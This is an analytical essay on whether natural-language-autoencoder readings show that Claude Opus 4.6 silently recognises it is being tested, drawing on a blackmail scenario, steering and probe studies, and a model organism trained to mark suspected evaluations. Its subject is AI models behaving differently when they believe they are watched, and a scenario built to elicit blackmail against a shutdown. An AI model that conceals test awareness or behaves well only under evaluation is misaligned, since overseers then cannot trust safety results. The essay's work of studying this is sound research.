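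Choosing one reading is harmless when all the surviving readings lead to the same action. An editor checking where the key is in a story doesn't need to know whether the model believes the key is there or only supposes it. But the difference matters to someone about to ask the model where a real key is, and naming only one of the two attitudes would hide the uncertainty that matters most to them.

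## A worked example: does this state say that the model is being tested?

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer named Kyle. The model reads that Kyle plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one run the model chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that puts network states into words, described a state from that run with the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this as unverbalized evaluation awareness, meaning that the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

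If they are right, the model's restraint is weak evidence of how it would treat a real engineer. This worry already affects safety testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting such remarks, but the count can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, however, Opus 4.5 recognized 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5%.

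Asking a model whether it was being tested measures its ability to recognize a test, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as this ability. But the model may work out that it was in a test only when asked, and it could also lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore prefer to look at the model's states from the time of the response.

### The rival readings

At least four propositions could lie behind a description like the one from the blackmail test. For each, there are texts that fit it and none of the others:

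| Reading | A text that fits only this reading |
| --- | --- |
| "This is a test" | A natural-looking request from someone the model knows to be evaluating it |
| "This text looks artificial" | A far-fetched story that a user is writing |
| "This has a benchmark's format" | A student's homework question with options A to D |
| "This text is about evaluations" | A conversation about how to design an exam for another model |

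More than one of these could be true of the same state. For example, a model might notice a benchmark's format and conclude that it is being tested. They are still rival explanations, because the published claim is true only if the model draws that conclusion, while noticing the format would be enough to produce many of the same descriptions.

Some of the descriptions the researchers counted as awareness fit the format reading at least as well. "This is a safety evaluation context" explicitly mentions a test, but "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" only identifies a style of question (MMLU is a popular set of multiple-choice exam questions). The NLA's early training may have encouraged such labels, because the instructions for Claude's summaries suggested describing genre, among other things.

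The idea of a test could also come from the NLA's verbalizer, the language model that writes the descriptions. It might infer "test" from a state that carries only "multiple-choice question". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it has less opportunity to do this than a model answering a follow-up question, because it receives one state instead of a whole conversation. That is plausible, but accurate reconstruction can't confirm it, because the false-start NLA in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* also rebuilt states well.

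The attitude is uncertain too. The model might believe that it is in a test, suspect it, or consider the idea and dismiss it.

### Fifty tokens per transcript

For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA describe the model's state at each one. Another language model then judged whether each description showed awareness of an evaluation. If it flagged at least one of the 50, the researchers counted the transcript as showing awareness.

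Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them, which leaves about six disagreements. The grader therefore reads descriptions much as people do, but this agreement is no evidence that the descriptions are true. The sample is also too small to reveal rare errors, and here they matter, since one error is enough to flag a transcript. Suppose that false flags occur at 0.1% of tokens, independently of one another. The share of transcripts with at least one is then:

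1 − 0.999^50 = 0.049

So an error rate of one in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake, and an error rate of 3% would flag 78%. If errors tend to occur in the same transcripts, both percentages will be lower.

Transcripts from ordinary use give a better idea of the error rate. The grader flagged two (4%) of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so "this text is about evaluations" was apparently the right reading of each. The researchers treat 4% as a rough noise floor, but these two flags don't look random. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%.

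Anthropic gives these rates for other material:

| Transcripts | Share flagged |
| --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems | 26% |
| A test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. Of the study's 16 evaluations, ten had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

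A constant error rate can't explain these differences. If flags were independent, about 0.6% of tokens would have to be flagged for 26% of transcripts to contain a flag, and about 0.02% for 1% of transcripts to contain one. On that assumption, flags were at least 30 times as common per token on SWE-bench Verified as in ordinary conversations. Errors could still be more common on some kinds of text than others, so the 4% from Claude Code is the fairer comparison for a coding benchmark.

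The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, the model openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the method flagged. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and if 1% of tokens carried the signal, 50 random picks would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Bad luck in sampling can explain only part of the shortfall, because even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's remark contained no sign of awareness. An unflagged transcript is therefore poor evidence that the model suspected nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only for comparisons; a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

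### Three manipulations

Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to strengthen or weaken it and checked whether the share of flagged transcripts rose or fell to match.

The researchers first compared the 16 evaluations with ordinary use. The controls included conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around safeguards. These conversations resemble safety tests in subject matter, but their rate of NLA-measured awareness was low, so unpleasant subject matter alone doesn't explain the awareness measured in the evaluations. Talk of evaluations doesn't explain it either, since most software problems don't concern evaluations. But benchmark problems differ from ordinary requests in purpose, format and naturalness all at once.

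The steering experiment used the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and its activations on a matched control prompt. Adding this difference to the model's states, scaled to a tenth of a state's typical length, raised the share of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations. Subtracting it lowered the share. This also happened on evaluations where the model never mentioned a test.

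Finally, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. One chemistry question originally began "You have prepared an unknown organic compound" and ended with four lettered options. In the new version, someone who has just run a compound through a lab instrument asks which of four substances it is, and thanks the model in advance. The flagged share fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

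These are the results that each reading would lead one to expect:

| Change | "Test" | "Artificial" | "Benchmark format" | "About evaluations" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation instead of ordinary use | More flags | More flags | More flags | Little change |
| Steering towards "undergoing testing" | More flags | Perhaps more | Perhaps more | More flags |
| More realistic prompts | Fewer flags | Fewer flags | Fewer flags | Little change |

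Together, the comparison with ordinary use and the rewriting are strong evidence against "about evaluations" as a general explanation, but they don't distinguish between the other three readings.

Steering might separate them, because the matched prompts presumably differed in what they stated about testing and not in format. But a direction that comes from a single pair of prompts may carry a good deal besides "I am being tested". Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions of this kind in ten small models, using several ways of announcing an evaluation and several ways of describing ordinary use, and found that they depended heavily on the phrasing. Two directions from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles, while two from the same wording but different tasks had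 a similarity above 0.99.

Steering can also produce an effect that the direction doesn't have in normal use. Heidari and colleagues found that pushing open models' states towards evaluation made the models talk more about being tested, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Without steering, a prompt's position along that direction hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations never above 0.19. Subtracting a direction is somewhat better evidence than adding it, because it removes flags that had appeared on their own. But if the directions for "test" and "benchmark format" overlap, subtraction would also remove those flags under the format reading.

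### Format as evidence of a test

Šekrst and Geld object that the three manipulations show only that some state tracks the difference between evaluation and ordinary use. They argue that a state that represented "artificial" or "benchmark format" would change in the same way. They are right about the benchmarks and the rewritten prompts. They are also right that the steering experiment leaves the question open, though its result fits "test" a little more naturally.

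The best reply is that the model may recognize a test by its format. Someone who sees a hall with rows of separate desks, each with a sealed paper, notices the desks and also believes that there is going to be an exam. Format also can't have produced "this is a safety evaluation context" in the blackmail test, which has no benchmark format, although the test's artificiality could have.

Larger models seem to rely on more than format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked open models to classify prompts as evaluation or real use and to give their reasons. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters cited formatting or artificial-looking inputs more than 90% of the time. For models with around 12 billion, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved the purpose of the prompt or memories of known benchmarks.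 If the trend continues, frontier models should cite such reasons more often. But the models gave these reasons when asked to look for tests, and the reasons may not match what happens inside a model working on an ordinary task.

This reply makes the belief plausible but doesn't establish it. A person can also see rows of desks without thinking of exams. To find out whether the model has concluded that it is being tested, researchers need cases where the format suggests a test but the purpose is something else, or where the purpose is a test but the format doesn't suggest one.

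### Crossing purpose with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a dataset of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It combined real benchmark questions, user requests from a chat dataset, the same kind of requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dataset of conversations that researchers use for testing. Devbunova trained one probe in the standard way, on benchmark questions against ordinary requests. The other trained on all four kinds of text. These are the percentages that each classed as evaluation:

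| Text | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User request rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational line from a test dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe detected almost nothing but format. The other probe looks much better, but it may have learned to recognize each text's source. The opening line of a conversation gives a reader little reason to think it comes from a test, so a score of 100% suggests that the probe was detecting some other feature of that dataset.

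Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same dataset to question 32 open models directly. The best reached an AUROC of 0.622, where 0.5 is chance, and several that had done well on ordinary transcripts fell to about chance. On another dataset, rewriting the prompts ruined some models' answers, but a probe on their activations still separated evaluation from real use with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the models keep a representation of the difference that doesn't depend on format. Noël's results weaken this conclusion. In the original version of that dataset, the evaluation prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, and the two can largely be told apart by surface features alone. Some of those features may have survived the rewriting.

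A better comparison for Opus 4.6 would use the same problem in every condition and make its purpose clear to the model:

| | Benchmark format | Ordinary format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test of the model | Lettered options, from a developer who will use the answer to score the model | A chatty message from the same developer |
| Not a test of the model | Lettered options, from a teacher who will use the answer to score pupils | A chatty message from the same teacher |

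Both rows mention scoring, so the interpretation "this text is about evaluations" predicts no difference between them. Researchers could also have people rate how natural the messages look and match the rows on those ratings, so that the interpretation "this text is artificial" predicts no difference either.

Suppose the NLA measure flags 30% and 24% of transcripts in the top row and 6% and 2% in the bottom row (these numbers are invented). Purpose makes an average difference of ((30 − 6) + (24 − 2))/2 = 23 percentage points, and format makes an average difference of ((30 − 24) + (6 − 2))/2 = 5. That would be strong evidence for "test" over "format". If the 24% and the 6% were swapped, the difference would be 5 points for purpose and 23 for format, which would favour the format reading.

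### A model with a visible sign of recognition

The closest thing to this experiment so far is Donnelly and colleagues' study of a specially trained version of Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught it to use the symbol without discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The researchers then told the model that it belonged to this family, and varied what else they told it about its situation. These are the percentages of answers that contained the symbol:

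| What the researchers added | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | HarmBench (harmful requests) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 99.7% | 5.0% |
| This is an evaluation | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| This is deployment | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| This is not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Format made a large difference when the model had no information about its purpose, but once the researchers told it whether it was in an evaluation, that statement mattered far more. When the prompt said "this is not an evaluation", the symbol disappeared from answers to the same exam questions, even though the statement mentions evaluations. We would expect this if the model uses format as evidence for the conclusion "I am being tested", but it might also have been obeying the prompt without believing it. The statement about deployment had much less effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model.

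The results also suggest that "this is a test" can mean two things. The new model tended to use the symbol on prompts where the original Qwen model had remarked on a test question (a correlation of 0.42), but not on prompts where the original had suspected that someone was testing its conduct (−0.09). The blackmail scenario is a test of conduct, so a method's success on exam questions is weak evidence that it would work there.

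Donnelly and colleagues used the symbol to check three ways of detecting recognition from activations, and none was reliable. Across four datasets, the best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72. They didn't try an NLA, though one trained on this model would directly test the method behind the Opus 4.6 claim.

The idea that models can recognize a test without saying so has better support. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to write a certain kind of programming annotation more often in evaluations. After the researchers removed every detectable mention of evaluation from their main model's reasoning, it still used the annotation 7 percentage points more often in evaluation-like settings. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points. But training gave these models the habit, and responding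 to evaluation-like cues needn't involve a belief that they are being tested.

### A Bayesian calculation

A Bayesian update multiplies the probability of each reading by the chance of the evidence if that reading were right, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a researcher starts with probabilities of 40% for "test", 40% for "format" and 20% for "about evaluations", and treats the findings as independent of one another under each reading. (I leave out "artificial" to keep the table short.)

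| Finding | Chance if "test" | Chance if "format" | Chance if "about evaluations" | Odds of "test" to "format" afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More flags on benchmarks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1:1 |
| Fewer flags on realistic prompts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1:1 |
| More flags after steering | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5:1 |

After the first two rows, the products are 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288 for "test", the same for "format", and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.012 for "about evaluations". Rescaled to add up to 100%, these are 49%, 49% and 2%. The probability of "test" has risen from 40% to 49%, but only because "about evaluations" has become less likely. The odds between "test" and "format" are unchanged, though a researcher who looked only at the probability of "test" might think the evidence had favoured it over "format".

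The steering result brings the probability of "test" to 59%. Suppose the researcher then runs the crossed comparison and finds that purpose matters much more than format. This result has a probability of 0.8 if "test" is right and 0.1 if either of the others is, so it raises the odds of "test" to "format" to 12:1 and the probability of "test" to 92%. If format mattered more instead, a result with a probability of 0.2 if "test" is right and 0.9 if either of the others is, the probability of "test" would fall to 24%. That one experiment would do more to settle the question than all the existing evidence in the table.

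Even 92% for "test" wouldn't establish that the model believes it is being tested. Such a belief should affect what the model does, for instance whether it expects its emails to reach a real Kyle. Researchers could change "test" to "real request" in an NLA description, steer the model with the difference, and ask it about these consequences. One reason for caution about how much the descriptions reveal is a study, cited by Bazzani and Mossing, in which NLAs and several other tools did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Anthropic therefore can't determine from a flagged transcript whether the model would have blackmailed a real engineer.

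The evidence supports, at most, the claim that in some evaluations Claude Opus 4.6 represents something that distinguishes them from ordinary use, without mentioning it. It may represent that they are tests, or only that they look like tests.
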